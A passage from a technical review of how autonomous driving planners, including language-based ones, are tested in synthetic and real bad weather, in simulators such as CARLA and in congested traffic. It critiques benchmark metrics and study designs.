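Research on such perturbations began with image classifiers and then moved to object detectors. Much of the driving work uses nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 twenty-second drives in Boston and Singapore. Dong and colleagues built nuScenes-C from it in 2023, with 27 perturbations of camera and lidar data. They altered only the validation data and left the training data clean, as *RoboFusion* (2024) notes, so the benchmark measures how a model handles faults it has not trained on. Each perturbation has five severities. Detection studies such as *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) report an average over all five, which can't distinguish a steady decline from a sudden failure at severity four.

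A tester also can't tell from a lower detection score whether the car would hit anything, since missing a parked car across the street may not matter. *GraphWorld* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured planning on nuScenes-C. Its model extends the SparseDrive planner with a learned summary of how nearby road users interact. The table gives the percentage of planned trajectories that collide with a recorded road user, averaged over the first three seconds.

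| Model | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| MomAD | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| GraphWorld | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

On clean data the four models have practically the same collision rate, while in fog SparseDrive's is about twice that of the others. That gap is probably real, but the differences among the other three are too small to interpret. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 samples, so if Song and colleagues used all of them, 0.17% is about ten colliding plans and 0.19% about eleven. Many samples were also taken half a second apart on the same drive, so one difficult moment can count several times.

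Measuring only a model's distance from the human path can miss an increase in collisions. *RoCA* (2025) reports results for a small version of SparseDrive on artificially darkened images. Further training on such images reduced the model's average distance from the human path from 0.577 to 0.547 metres, but raised its collision rate from 0.145% to 0.228%.

### Language-based planners under the same faults

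Liao and colleagues compared planners with and without a language model on 250 nuScenes scenes, using six perturbations at three severities. They score collisions by a ratio with a penalty for invalid outputs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{\text{collision rate, altered}}{\text{collision rate, clean}} \times \left(1 + \frac{\text{invalid outputs}}{\text{samples}}\right)$$

Under motion blur, the collision rate of UniAD, a planner without a language model, rose from 0.13% to 1.18%, a ratio of 908%. The rate for OpenEMMA, a language-based planner, went from 0.58% to 0.54%, a ratio of 93%. Liao and colleagues conclude from results like these that language-based planners are more robust, though they concede that OpenEMMA's ratio is low because its rate on clean images was so high. That rate was higher than UniAD's in fog (0.56%). The lowest rate in fog among the camera-only systems from earlier work was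 0.30%, for VAD, which has no language model. Because a high clean rate can make the ratio look good, it's safer to report both rates than their ratio.

In fog, Liao and colleagues' own model, RoboDriveVLM, had a collision rate of 0.29% with cameras alone and 0.17% with lidar and radar added. Part of this advantage comes from the test, because they altered the camera and lidar data but apparently left the radar clean. For darkness, they left the lidar scans unaltered too, because darkness doesn't affect lidar. Yet darkness was the worst condition for the full model and raised its trajectory error from 0.39 to 0.57 metres. The model evidently didn't rely on the intact lidar when the cameras failed.

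Fu and colleagues ran a larger comparison on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real recordings, with 12,146 test scenes. The planner proposes four seconds of driving, and NAVSIM calculates a score from 0 to 100:

$$\text{PDMS} = 100 \times \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision and C for comfort. Because the formula multiplies by NC and DAC, a plan that leaves the road scores zero however good the rest is. In one scene, six plans lay within half a metre of one another, yet two scored about 87 and four scored zero. Here are the scores for some of the models:

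| Model | Clean | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-8B | 90.91 | 88.70 | 89.06 | 85.09 |
| Qwen-Drive | 90.50 | 89.01 | 90.00 | 88.72 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.35 | 82.57 | 84.83 | 78.28 |
| AutoVLA | 89.48 | 59.22 | 79.75 | 56.87 |
| OneVL | 88.93 | 86.19 | 87.58 | 86.13 |

All five models score within two points of each other on clean images, but in snow AutoVLA scores more than 30 points below Qwen-Drive. Snow reversed the order of 17 of the 55 pairs among the 11 models that Fu and colleagues ranked, so clean scores are almost no help in choosing among the top models for a snowy city.

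Guo and Song found that fog raised Qwen-Drive's collision rate, which complicates its good score. The two studies used different recordings and different fog, but the choice of scenes may matter more. NAVSIM's average covers thousands of scenes, many of which may not require the car to react to anyone, while Guo and Song tested only scenes with somebody in the way. A tester should report results for scenes with somebody in the way separately.

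Test results also depend on whether the developer trained the model on the same perturbations. Fu and colleagues trained a planner on blurred and darkened images, and its average loss under those two faults fell from 2.20 points to 0.38. The training also helped with motion blur, but hardly at all with noise or image compression. A good result in synthetic fog may likewise reflect only training on the same fog formula, so a tester should keep some perturbations secret.

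### Questions about bad-weather scenes

Unlike these scores, question-answering benchmarks test what a model writes, but they usually don't require it to drive. *AD2-Bench* (Wei, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) contains about 10,000 real images of rain, snow, fog, sandstorms, night and complicated traffic. Experts wrote the answers, and for about 5,400 images they split the reasoning into steps, starting with the weather, then covering the important vehicles and pedestrians, and ending with a driving suggestion.

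Wei and colleagues tested 12 openly available general-purpose models, most with a language model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best averaged 57%. Several models described light fog as clear weather, and one described it as sunny. In a rainy scene, the models missed a distant car making a U-turn ahead, and one described a tram that did not exist.

Leading a model through the steps raised the top score for reasoning from about 44% to 63%. This large gain needs careful interpretation, because another language model did the grading and only one of the four step-by-step measures compares the answers with the experts' answers. The other three measure plausibility, by rating whether each step follows from the last, whether the chain is coherent and whether it supports the final decision. A chain that starts from "the road is clear" and ends with "maintain speed" can score well on all three even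 in thick fog.

AD2-Bench also lacks a matching set of easy scenes, so a score of 57% doesn't show how much of the failure the weather caused. *UniDrive* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this by splitting one set of real recordings by condition. Its model, also called UniDrive, describes the main hazard in words and draws a box around it. The score is the percentage overlap between this box and a human annotator's.

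| Model | Day, clear | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDrive | 61.2 | 56.1 | 57.5 |
| Video-LLaMA | 42.8 | 34.2 | 36.1 |

UniDrive lost 8% of its overlap at night, while Video-LLaMA, a general video model, lost 20%. However, the "day, clear" figures are identical to those Gao and colleagues report for the whole validation set, so the baseline may include the night and rain scenes. If it does, the true losses are larger than the table shows.

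The box reveals errors that the text alone would not. In one failure, a pedestrian was walking in the car's lane, but UniDrive boxed a large parked vehicle and advised moving slightly and passing. Its sentence described a parked vehicle reasonably well, so only the box's location showed that the model had picked the wrong hazard.

### Answers without usable images

A model can give a correct answer without using the image. If the right action is to keep going in 70% of a benchmark's scenes, always answering "keep going" scores 70% in any weather, even total darkness. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that models tested on DriveBench, which applies 15 perturbations, relied considerably on such prior expectations when images were degraded. A model whose answers stay the same in fog may therefore be ignoring the image.

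The same problem affects trajectories. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which planners on nuScenes barely got worse when testers blanked the camera images. The car's current speed and direction are enough to predict most of its path over the next three seconds, since drivers usually carry on as before.

A simple way to check how much a model relies on its camera is to replace every image with uniform grey and measure how many points the model loses, as Fu and colleagues did. Across the models they compared before and after reinforcement learning, those that lost more with grey images also tended to lose more under the perturbations. An early version of NoRD, one of the VLAs, had small losses partly because it made little use of the camera. It scored 76.8 in rain, slightly above its clean score of 76.6.

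Every fog test should include this grey-image run. Suppose a model loses 2 points in fog. If it loses 40 with grey images, it was using the camera and the fog did little harm. If it loses only 3, the camera was contributing little to begin with, and the fog removed most of that. Written explanations can be tested in a similar way, by checking whether the model still names pedestrians and traffic lights when the image is plain grey.

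### Synthetic and real bad weather

Real bad-weather recordings contain things the formulas leave out, such as spray from trucks, smeared windscreens, covered lane markings and people hurrying with their heads down. Wei and colleagues used existing collections, including ACDC and DAWN, because they considered synthetic images neither realistic nor varied enough. The review *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes another collection, Ithaca365, which has rain and snow scenes for robustness research.

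Recordings made in real bad weather also give a better reference path. A person who drove through fog probably slowed down, so the average displacement error (ADE) doesn't penalise a model for doing the same. It does penalise the model when synthetic fog is added to a drive recorded in clear weather.

A real rainy drive has no matching dry drive, since the traffic is different and usually the street is too. Severe weather is also rare in the recordings, partly because test drivers stay home in it. Guo and Song combined the two approaches by adding synthetic dirt to real night and rain recordings. Hiding the road user changed the plans in these recordings too, and it raised the collision rate of both tested planners at night. This supports their finding about hidden hazards, though the dirt was still artificial.

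Synthetic weather is best for finding which condition makes a model fail and at what severity, while real recordings are best for checking whether the failure also occurs in real weather. If a model fails in synthetic fog but not in real fog of similar density, the fog formula is the first thing to check. Neither kind of recording is enough to determine how a car will behave on the road.

### What changes from one moment to the next

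Most perturbations change each frame independently. Fu and colleagues, for instance, draw new image noise for every camera and frame. A model that combines four frames can halve this noise by averaging. But a drop of water on the lens hides the same spot in all four frames, so averaging can't recover the view. Perturbing frames independently can also make a test too hard, since rain that jumps about at random may confuse a model that tracks motion.

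When Guo and Song altered only the current frame and left the three earlier ones clean, as when a car turns into low sun, safety hardly changed. The serious effects came when all four frames were altered. Testers therefore need video instead of stills, with perturbations that persist and move as they would in reality. *DRIVE-C* (2026) provides matching clean and degraded video clips, with 12 perturbations at five severities.

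Even with perfect video, the model can't influence what happens next. Suppose the recorded car is approaching a stopped van 50 metres away at 12 metres per second, and the tester adds fog with 100 metres' visibility. The model plans to slow to 8 metres per second. Two seconds later, the next image still comes from the recorded car, which is now 26 metres from the van, where 46% of the van's contrast remains. A car that had followed the plan would be about 34 metres away, with 36% of the contrast and more time to brake. The test can't show whether that car would have stopped.

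The model's speed history also comes from a driver with a clear view, so it still shows a car travelling at its clear-day speed when the images show fog. A model that relies on that history will keep going and score well for it, because it is judged against the human path. Other road users follow their recorded tracks too, so if the model brakes sharply for a patch of haze, the driver behind will neither brake nor hit it.

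## Driving through bad weather in simulation

A simulator removes the main limitation of recorded drives because the run continues until the car stops behind the van or hits it. The weather is harder to trust, because a simulator can add convincing rain to the camera image while still simulating a dry road.

### Running the routes

The tester first chooses a fixed set of routes, each with a start, a destination and usually a scripted event, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. The model drives every route in clear daylight and then in each of the other settings, for instance fog at dusk and rain at night, with the same traffic and random seed. The tester reports a separate score for each setting.

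One run per setting is rarely enough, because a model may drive the same route differently in the same weather. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) reran a hard-braking scenario three times with two expert programs that researchers use to generate training data in CARLA. The rule-based program drove at identical speeds each time. The other, Think2Drive, was trained by reinforcement learning, and its speed had an average standard deviation of 3 metres per second between runs. A tester who ran Think2Drive once in clear air and once in fog could easily mistake that variation for an effect of the fog.

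### The driving score

Most tests in CARLA report the driving score. Under the rules in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the score for one route is

$$\text{DS} = R \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

where $R$ is the percentage of the route completed, $p_j$ is the penalty factor for offence type $j$, and $n_j$ is the number of times the car committed it. Suppose a car completes 90% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light. Its score is 90 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 90 × 0.42 = 37.8. The overall score is the mean over all routes.

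Many papers still use those factors, but they are no longer CARLA's current ones. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces the product with

$$\text{DS} = \frac{R}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

| Offence | Factor $p$ (version 2.0) | Coefficient $c$ (version 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
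| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The same drive now scores 90 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 42.9. A published driving score therefore means little unless readers know which version of the rules was used, and CARLA advises against comparing scores between the two versions.

CARLA made the change in March 2025 because participants had learned to raise their scores by stopping early. For example, under the old rule, a model that hits another vehicle once in every quarter of a route scores 18.0 if it stops halfway and only 13.0 if it finishes. Under the new rule, it scores 20.8 for half the route and 26.3 for all of it. The old rule is a particular problem for weather tests because collisions become more frequent in a storm, so a model that stops halfway can outscore one that continues.

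Both versions of the score are misleading when the car should stop. If a storm lies outside the operational design domain (ODD), the car should enter a minimal risk condition. Suppose it stops safely after 20% of the route and stays there. CARLA ends the run after 180 simulated seconds without any action, and the car scores 20. A car that drives through the storm and finishes the route but hits one vehicle scores 60 under the old rule and 58.8 under the new one. A tester should score runs outside the ODD separately, by whether the car stopped in time and in a safe place.

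Both versions also include a penalty for driving more slowly than nearby traffic, which CARLA can apply after each quarter of the route. If the simulated traffic keeps its clear-day speed in fog, a car that sensibly slows down loses points. In the worst case, this penalty alone reduces the score of an otherwise perfect drive from 100 to 24 under the old rule and to 38 under the new one. Route completion, collisions and speed are therefore worth reporting for each weather setting, alongside the driving score.

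### Bench2Drive

A long route makes the driving score erratic. With 90% of a route completed, a car scores 90 if it runs no red lights, 63 if it runs one and 44.1 if it runs two. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses 220 short routes in CARLA, five for each of 44 scenario types. Each route is about 150 metres long and has a single scenario, such as merging into slow traffic or passing a parked car whose door opens. Besides the driving score, *Bench2Drive* reports the success rate, which is the percentage of routes that the car finishes in time and without an offence. The benchmark follows the older product rule, but its team removed the penalty for slow driving in August 2024, which makes the score fairer to a car that slows down for fog.

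The five routes for each scenario have different weather, so the benchmark tests whether a model can cope with some variety. But the routes are also in different towns, so if a model merges successfully on a sunny route and crashes on a rainy one, the cause could be the rain, the road or the position of the other cars. Averaging over all the rainy routes doesn't solve this, because they may include harder scenarios than the sunny ones. There are also few routes to average. Jia and colleagues' training data has 23 kinds of weather, and if the 220 test routes were spread evenly over them, there would be fewer than ten for each.

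To isolate the effect of weather, a tester can keep the routes and override their weather settings. Running all 220 routes in clear daylight, daytime fog and daytime rain takes 660 runs and lets the tester compare results on the same route across conditions.

The official training data may also teach a model to drive through fog at its clear-day speed. Jia and colleagues recorded the data with Think2Drive, which receives the true positions of other road users from the simulator even in fog, so it has no obvious reason to slow down. The current leading models trained on a different dataset, LEAD, whose creators tried to narrow the gap between the information available to the expert driver and to the model imitating it.

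Aghajanzadeh, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, collected recent Bench2Drive results for models with and without a language model:

| Model | Language model | Driving score | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT, language model on | yes | 97.0 | 89.4 |
| BridgeDrive | no | 96.3 | 89.3 |
| DRIFT, language model off | no | 96.0 | 86.5 |
| TFv6 | no | 95.2 | 86.8 |
| LinkVLA | yes | 91.0 | 74.6 |
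| SimLingo | yes | 85.1 | 67.3 |
| AutoVLA | yes | 78.8 | 57.7 |
| ORION | yes | 77.7 | 54.6 |

DRIFT, a model that produces written explanations of its driving, now has the top score on Bench2Drive, but probably not because of the explanations. It contains a small language model that writes a comment giving the car's action and a justification. The planner can use the internal values behind that comment, or a less compute-intensive substitute that another part of the network derives from the sensor data. The best score came from running the language model on every second frame. Running it on every frame scored 96.1, practically the same as not running it. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues chose the every-second-frame setting using Bench2Drive itself, and they call the gain only indicative. The result still shows that a driving model can produce written explanations without driving worse.

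Training data probably accounts for much of the spread in the table. DRIFT, BridgeDrive and TFv6 all trained on about a million LEAD frames, while ORION trained on 234,000 frames from the official set. In June 2026, the public *Bench2Drive* ranking still listed BridgeDrive at 86.9, nearly ten points lower than in the table, perhaps for a version trained on different data.

These scores each combine results from all 220 routes. DRIFT fails on about 23 of them, and its success rate would be the same whether those 23 were foggy or sunny. A score of 97 is therefore poor evidence that a model drives well in fog.

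### Work zones in fog and storms

In *WZPlanner*, Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026) varied the weather while keeping the routes fixed. They built 76 work-zone scenarios in CARLA, with layouts such as lane closures, merges and detours. They placed 12 in each of five towns and 16 in a sixth, Town10. Every model drove each scenario on a clear day, in fog at dusk and in a storm at night, for a total of 228 runs per model. If the simulator crashed, they repeated the run with the same seed. They did not exclude any run because of how the car drove.

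Sahu and colleagues built BoundaryFormer++, which outputs the edges of the lanes and the work zone along with possible paths, so an engineer can see where it places the row of cones. One version plans from a camera and the other from a camera and lidar. They compared both versions with SimLingo and with TransFuser++, which also uses a camera and lidar.

| | BoundaryFormer++, camera and lidar | BoundaryFormer++, camera | SimLingo | TransFuser++ |
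|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score, clear day | 68.7 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 25.4 |
| Driving score, foggy dusk | 64.3 | 63.8 | 60.6 | 26.3 |
| Driving score, storm at night | 60.6 | 58.4 | 60.3 | 26.1 |
| Driving score, all runs | 64.5 | 62.8 | 60.5 | 26.0 |
| Route completed (%) | 87.1 | 87.5 | 74.1 | 49.4 |
| Perfect runs, of 228 | 76 | 69 | 87 | 3 |
| Collisions | 47 | 47 | 71 | 261 |

On these figures, BoundaryFormer++ scored about 8 points lower in the storm than on clear days, while SimLingo lost almost nothing. SimLingo's small loss depends on Town10, where it scored 54.4 on clear days and 74.7 in storms. There is no obvious reason a storm at night would make a work zone easier, and with 16 scenarios per setting and one scored run of each, chance is a more likely explanation. Without Town10, the two models lost nearly the same amount. On the remaining 60 scenarios, SimLingo fell from about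 62 on clear days to 56 in storms, and BoundaryFormer++ with lidar fell from about 68 to 61.

The results in the TransFuser++ row also change little with the weather, but for a different reason. The model drove so badly on clear days that bad weather could not make its results much worse.

BoundaryFormer++ has the highest driving score, but SimLingo finished more routes perfectly. SimLingo tended either to complete a work zone without fault or to fail badly, with more collisions and less of the route completed. The lead in driving score is not statistically significant, so this test does not establish that BoundaryFormer++ drives better in work zones.

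The three settings also change light and weather together, so a drop in performance between the clear day and the foggy dusk could come from the fog or from the low light. Adding a clear dusk and a clear night would separate the two effects but would require 152 more runs per model.

Road layout seems to have mattered more than weather. On a subset of 208 routes, BoundaryFormer++ with lidar averaged 85 points where the lane ran straight and stayed open, and 45 where the car had to shift sideways and return. Some of these groups are small, and the second has only nine routes, but the 40-point gap, which weather averages alone would not show, is much larger than the 8-point gap between clear day and storm.

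### Where the weather had no effect

BoundaryFormer++ chooses only the path. A fixed rule sets the speed from the distance $d$ to the nearest obstacle ahead, which a separate lidar measures in both versions of the model:

$$v = \sqrt{2a(d - 3)}$$

The rule assumes braking at $a$ = 2 metres per second squared, leaves a margin of 3 metres, and caps the speed at 8.9 metres per second. With an obstacle 10 metres ahead, the car has 7 metres in which to stop, so it may drive at up to √(2 × 2 × 7) = 5.3 metres per second. Even the version labelled "camera" therefore needs lidar to avoid hitting obstacles.

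In CARLA, the lidar that sets the speed measures distance as well in a storm as on a clear day. The documentation for Scenic, a programming language for describing simulated scenes, repeats the statement in CARLA's own reference that the settings for clouds, rain and puddles affect only the colour camera. A real storm would make the lidar lose distant points and pick up false ones. If the 8-point drop for BoundaryFormer++ isn't due to chance, it must therefore come from worse paths.

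The model's readable output was also fragile, though Sahu and colleagues tested this by changing the town rather than the weather. They scored the predicted work-zone edges with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that counts both missed and false detections. The camera version scored 0.72 in the towns used for training and 0.17 in four new ones. The low score was partly due to the confidence threshold, below which the software discards an edge. In one town, lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.03 raised F1 from 0.08 to 0.36 without changing any of the predicted curves. An engineer looking at the display might think the model had missed cones that it had placed correctly but with low confidence. This check is worth repeating in fog, where confidence may also fall.

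### Adding a thermal image

Some of the largest reported gains in simulated fog come from adding a sensor. In *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2026) present FusionProxy, a program that merges a camera image with a thermal image, which shows heat. The output has the same format as a colour image, so an existing driving model can use it without retraining. They tested it in CARLA with an unchanged copy of CILRS, a driving network that turns camera images into steering, throttle and brake commands. CILRS had been trained only on colour images.

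| Setting | Success, camera only (%) | Success, with thermal image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Town02, fog | 52.4 | 96.5 |
| Town03, fog | 48.2 | 93.8 |
| Town02, night | 55.1 | 94.2 |
| Town03, night | 50.8 | 91.5 |

The paper's main text gives 86.5% for Town02 instead of 96.5%, with the same starting point of 52.4%, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint. The main text also describes Town02 as unseen, while the appendix says CILRS was trained there. The gain is large with either figure, at 34 or 44 percentage points.

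The thermal image is the weak point because CARLA has no physically accurate thermal camera. Guo and colleagues instead derived the image from the simulator's labels, which record what object each pixel belongs to, so a pedestrian is still marked in dense fog. A real thermal camera would lose range in those conditions. A car parked overnight may also be hard to make out in a real thermal image, since it may be barely warmer than the road.

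The experiment is better read as a diagnosis of why CILRS fails in bad weather and darkness. Most of the failures disappeared when the simulator supplied the information that fog or darkness had hidden, so they came from perception and not from poor decisions about what the model could see. A tester can diagnose other models the same way, by restoring hidden information in the simulator and measuring how much of the lost performance returns.

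Guo and colleagues also tested FusionProxy on real thermal images, where an object detector's score rose from 58.2 to 75.2 out of 100. This supports the use of thermal cameras, but the test involved no driving, so the 96.5% still applies only to simulated fog with nearly ideal thermal data. A person can look at the merged image to see what went into CILRS, but the image doesn't explain what CILRS did.

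### Learning to slow down

Another approach is to train the model on a driver that adapts to the weather. *E2ETrADS* describes a model that learned by imitating an expert program in CARLA, in normal and bad weather. The expert's planner changes its behaviour with the conditions, unlike an expert that sees through fog and drives as usual. In bad weather, the model adjusted its speed. It also committed fewer offences, kept to its lane better and missed fewer turns than TransFuser, an earlier camera and lidar model.

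This is the right behaviour to train, but the abstract doesn't report how large these effects are, and the comparison may not isolate their cause. If TransFuser trained on less bad weather, the extra data could account for the difference. A fair test would be to train both models on the same recordings, then train a second version of the new model with an expert that ignores the weather. The abstract also credits the model with "human-like reasoning", based on how it drives in rare situations, but good driving in those situations doesn't give a tester an explanation to check.

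A model that slows down in simulated rain may also get too little credit, because in CARLA the road stays dry. A car's braking distance is

$$s = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ is the friction between tyres and road, and $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared. At 12 metres per second it needs about 10 metres to stop on a dry road with $\mu$ = 0.7, and 21 metres on a slippery one with $\mu$ = 0.35. Heavy rain in CARLA changes the image but leaves the first figure in place. A model that ignores the wet road and brakes late will stop in time in the simulator and might hit the car ahead on a real street.

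The tester has to add the missing physics. CARLA has friction triggers, boxes on the road that change the grip of any wheel inside them, and lets users alter a vehicle's physics while the simulation runs. Before testing a model, it makes sense to measure the simulated car's stopping distance under hard braking from the same speed in each weather setting. If the distance is the same in sun and rain, the test covers only perception and the model's reaction to what it perceives. CARLA's *Releases* records a change of physics engine in version 0.10.0, so friction values tuned in one version need rechecking in another.

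Real drivers usually slow down and leave longer gaps in rain, but CARLA's rain setting doesn't make simulated drivers do so. The tester has to reduce their speeds and lengthen their gaps separately, preferably using measurements from the city being simulated.

### Three kinds of simulator

CARLA is a driving simulator built on a game engine. Artists build its streets, and software renders each image. Testers can set the weather, which makes it easy to compare a model's driving on the same route in clear weather and in rain. However, the rain is only as realistic as the rendering, and a model may fail because the images look artificial rather than because of the rain.

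AlpaSim instead turns images recorded on real drives into a three-dimensional scene, then renders it from wherever the simulated car goes. A scene recorded in rain contains real reflections and clutter. The rendering gets less reliable as the car moves away from the recorded path, and rain makes this worse because reflections shift with the viewpoint and drops on the lens aren't part of the street. The tester also can't turn off the rain to get a matching dry run. This approach is starting to overlap with game engines, because CARLA now supports NuRec, NVIDIA's format for rebuilt scenes.

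NAVSIM v2 uses a method called pseudo-simulation, which needs less computation. Before the test, software renders images from positions near the recorded path. The model plans once from the real images and again from the rendered ones, and the evaluator gives more weight to the positions closest to where the first plan would have taken the car. One of the rendered images might show roughly what the car that slowed down for fog would have seen on its way to the stopped van. The model never drives continuously, though, so the test can miss an error that builds up over ten or twenty seconds.

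| In rain, does it reproduce: | CARLA | AlpaSim | NAVSIM v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on the camera? | Yes, as drawn | Yes, if the recording was rainy | Yes, if the recording was rainy |
| Reduced grip? | Only if the tester changes the friction | Only if the vehicle model includes it | Only if the vehicle model includes it |
| Slower traffic? | Only if the tester slows it | Yes, while other cars follow a rainy recording | Yes, while other cars follow a rainy recording |

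Rebuilt scenes have an advantage with traffic because the recorded drivers were driving in rain. But a car that only follows its recording can't respond to the tested car, and if software controls it instead, the tester has to check whether the software drives as people do in rain. None of the three approaches gets tire grip from images, so the simulated car can brake as if the road were dry even when a rebuilt street looks wet in every detail.

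The choice of simulator can also change which model scores higher. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested both DRIFT and Qwen-Drive, which had held up well in Fu and colleagues' synthetic fog. In AlpaSim, Qwen-Drive scored 91.7 and DRIFT 89.5. On the hard part of NAVSIM v2, DRIFT scored 32.8 and Qwen-Drive 30.5. Qwen-Drive receives images from more cameras and more points in time than DRIFT, which may help more in one test than in the other. These are overall scores, so to compare the models for a rainy city, a tester would have to repeat both tests using only the rainy recordings.

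## Testing in congested traffic

The other vehicles in simulated congestion have to respond to the tested car, whereas simulated rain has to look right and make the road slippery. The software that drives those vehicles therefore limits how good a test in heavy traffic can be.

### What makes dense traffic hard

Slow and stopped vehicles hide people. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a bus 10 metres ahead. A car that responds after 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 9 metres to stop if it is travelling at 10 metres per second, but almost 15 metres if it is travelling at 13 metres per second. To stop in time, the faster car would have to start slowing down before the pedestrian is visible.

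*Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a CARLA benchmark that puts trucks and vans in the line of sight and adds jaywalking pedestrians or cyclists to every scenario. The paper's model also receives images from roadside cameras, which can cover the area behind a truck. It completed 98.2% of the route on average, but offences lowered its driving score by about 22 points, to 76.0.

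Merging is hard in congested traffic because no gap in a full lane is long enough, so human drivers edge forward until somebody lets them in. A planner that predicts everyone will keep their speed will classify every merge as unsafe and wait indefinitely, while one that predicts everyone will brake will eventually hit a driver who doesn't.

Junctions add the risk of deadlock, where several cars enter without room to leave on the far side and block one another. A planner also has to tell a queue from an obstacle, since it should wait behind a queue, but a parked delivery van may not move for hours.

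### Measuring density

"Dense" means different things in different papers, so a tester should report numbers. Density $k$ is the number of vehicles per kilometre of lane. If the average vehicle is $\ell$ metres long, the average gap between vehicles in metres is

$$g = \frac{1000}{k} - \ell$$

The time gap is the distance between vehicles divided by their speed. With 40 vehicles per kilometre, each 4.5 metres long, the average distance is 20.5 metres. The time gap is then 2.05 seconds at 10 metres per second and 4.1 seconds at 5 metres per second.

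The share of time that vehicles spend stopped, say below 0.5 metres per second, separates slow but moving traffic from a standing queue. All three measures should come from traffic near the tested car during the run, for example within 100 metres. The number of vehicles the simulator created at the start is a poor substitute because traffic bunches up.

### NoCrash

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) introduced NoCrash, the benchmark that made traffic density a standard test setting. A model drives the same 25 routes in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. A run succeeds if the car arrives in time without a collision above a set force. Running a red light doesn't end the run.

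*Scaling Vision-based End-to-End Driving with Multi-View Attention Learning* (2023) lists 15 vehicles and 50 pedestrians for the regular setting, and 70 vehicles and 150 pedestrians for the dense one. The benchmark's two towns have 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of road, so 70 vehicles would be 24 per kilometre in the larger town and 50 in the smaller. With one lane in each direction, even the smaller town would have only about 25 vehicles per kilometre of lane, with an average gap of about 35 metres. The paper reports that the default dense setting always led to deadlocks at intersections, although these densities hardly seem high enough for a jam.

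*End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) added a "busy" traffic level between regular and dense to avoid the dense level's congestion. A tester who keeps the dense level should record which vehicle stopped first, because a deadlock among the simulated drivers isn't a failure of the tested model.

The 2019 results for CILRS, the camera-based network that Guo and colleagues later tested in fog, show how much traffic affected its driving. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

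| | Empty | Regular | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97 | 83 | 42 |
| New weather | 96 | 77 | 47 |
| New town | 66 | 49 | 23 |
| New town and weather | 90 | 56 | 24 |

In dense traffic under the training conditions, 24% of runs ended when the car hit a pedestrian, 18% when it hit another vehicle and 13% when it hit something else.

Models have improved since, but dense traffic remains hard even with perfect perception. In *PlanRL*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a planner that receives the positions of all road users from the simulator. It succeeded on 92% of dense routes in the larger town and 80% in the smaller one, although it had trained in both.

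### Replayed, rule-based and learned traffic

The simplest way to get realistic traffic is log replay, in which the other road users repeat their recorded movements. This works only while the tested car does what the recorded driver did. Suppose that driver merged in front of a van, which slowed to make room. If the tested model waits, the van still slows, even though no car is merging. If the model merges into a different gap, in front of a taxi, the replayed taxi drives into it, though a real driver would probably have braked.

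Replay can also make a test too easy. The recorded traffic leaves a moving gap where the original car was, so a model that copies the human path always has room. A model that freezes causes no jam behind it, because the recorded cars keep moving as they originally did.

Rule-based traffic does react. The usual choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets each vehicle's acceleration:

$$a = a_{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

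Here $a_{\max}$ is the maximum acceleration, $v$ the vehicle's speed, $v_0$ its desired speed and $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead. The target gap $s^*$ grows with speed and with how fast the vehicle is approaching the one ahead. The formula produces believable queues, but it has no term for a car edging in from the side. An IDM vehicle therefore doesn't yield until the other car counts as the vehicle ahead.

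In learned traffic, a model trained to imitate recorded drivers controls simulated vehicles. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a model that updates the vehicles interacting most with the tested car ten times a second, while the rest follow the recording. They scored realism by comparing each kind of simulated traffic with the recordings. One measure uses time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. They made histograms of these times for the simulation and the recordings, then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which is zero when the histograms are identical.

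| | Log replay | IDM | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence in time to collision (× 100) | not given | 6.15 | 1.49 |
| Variety of paths (entropy) | 0.988 | 0.841 | 0.987 |
| Vehicles leaving the drivable area (%) | 4.36 | 0.0 | 4.79 |
| Collisions among other vehicles (%) | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Collisions with the tested car (%) | 1.53 | 2.33 | 1.45 |

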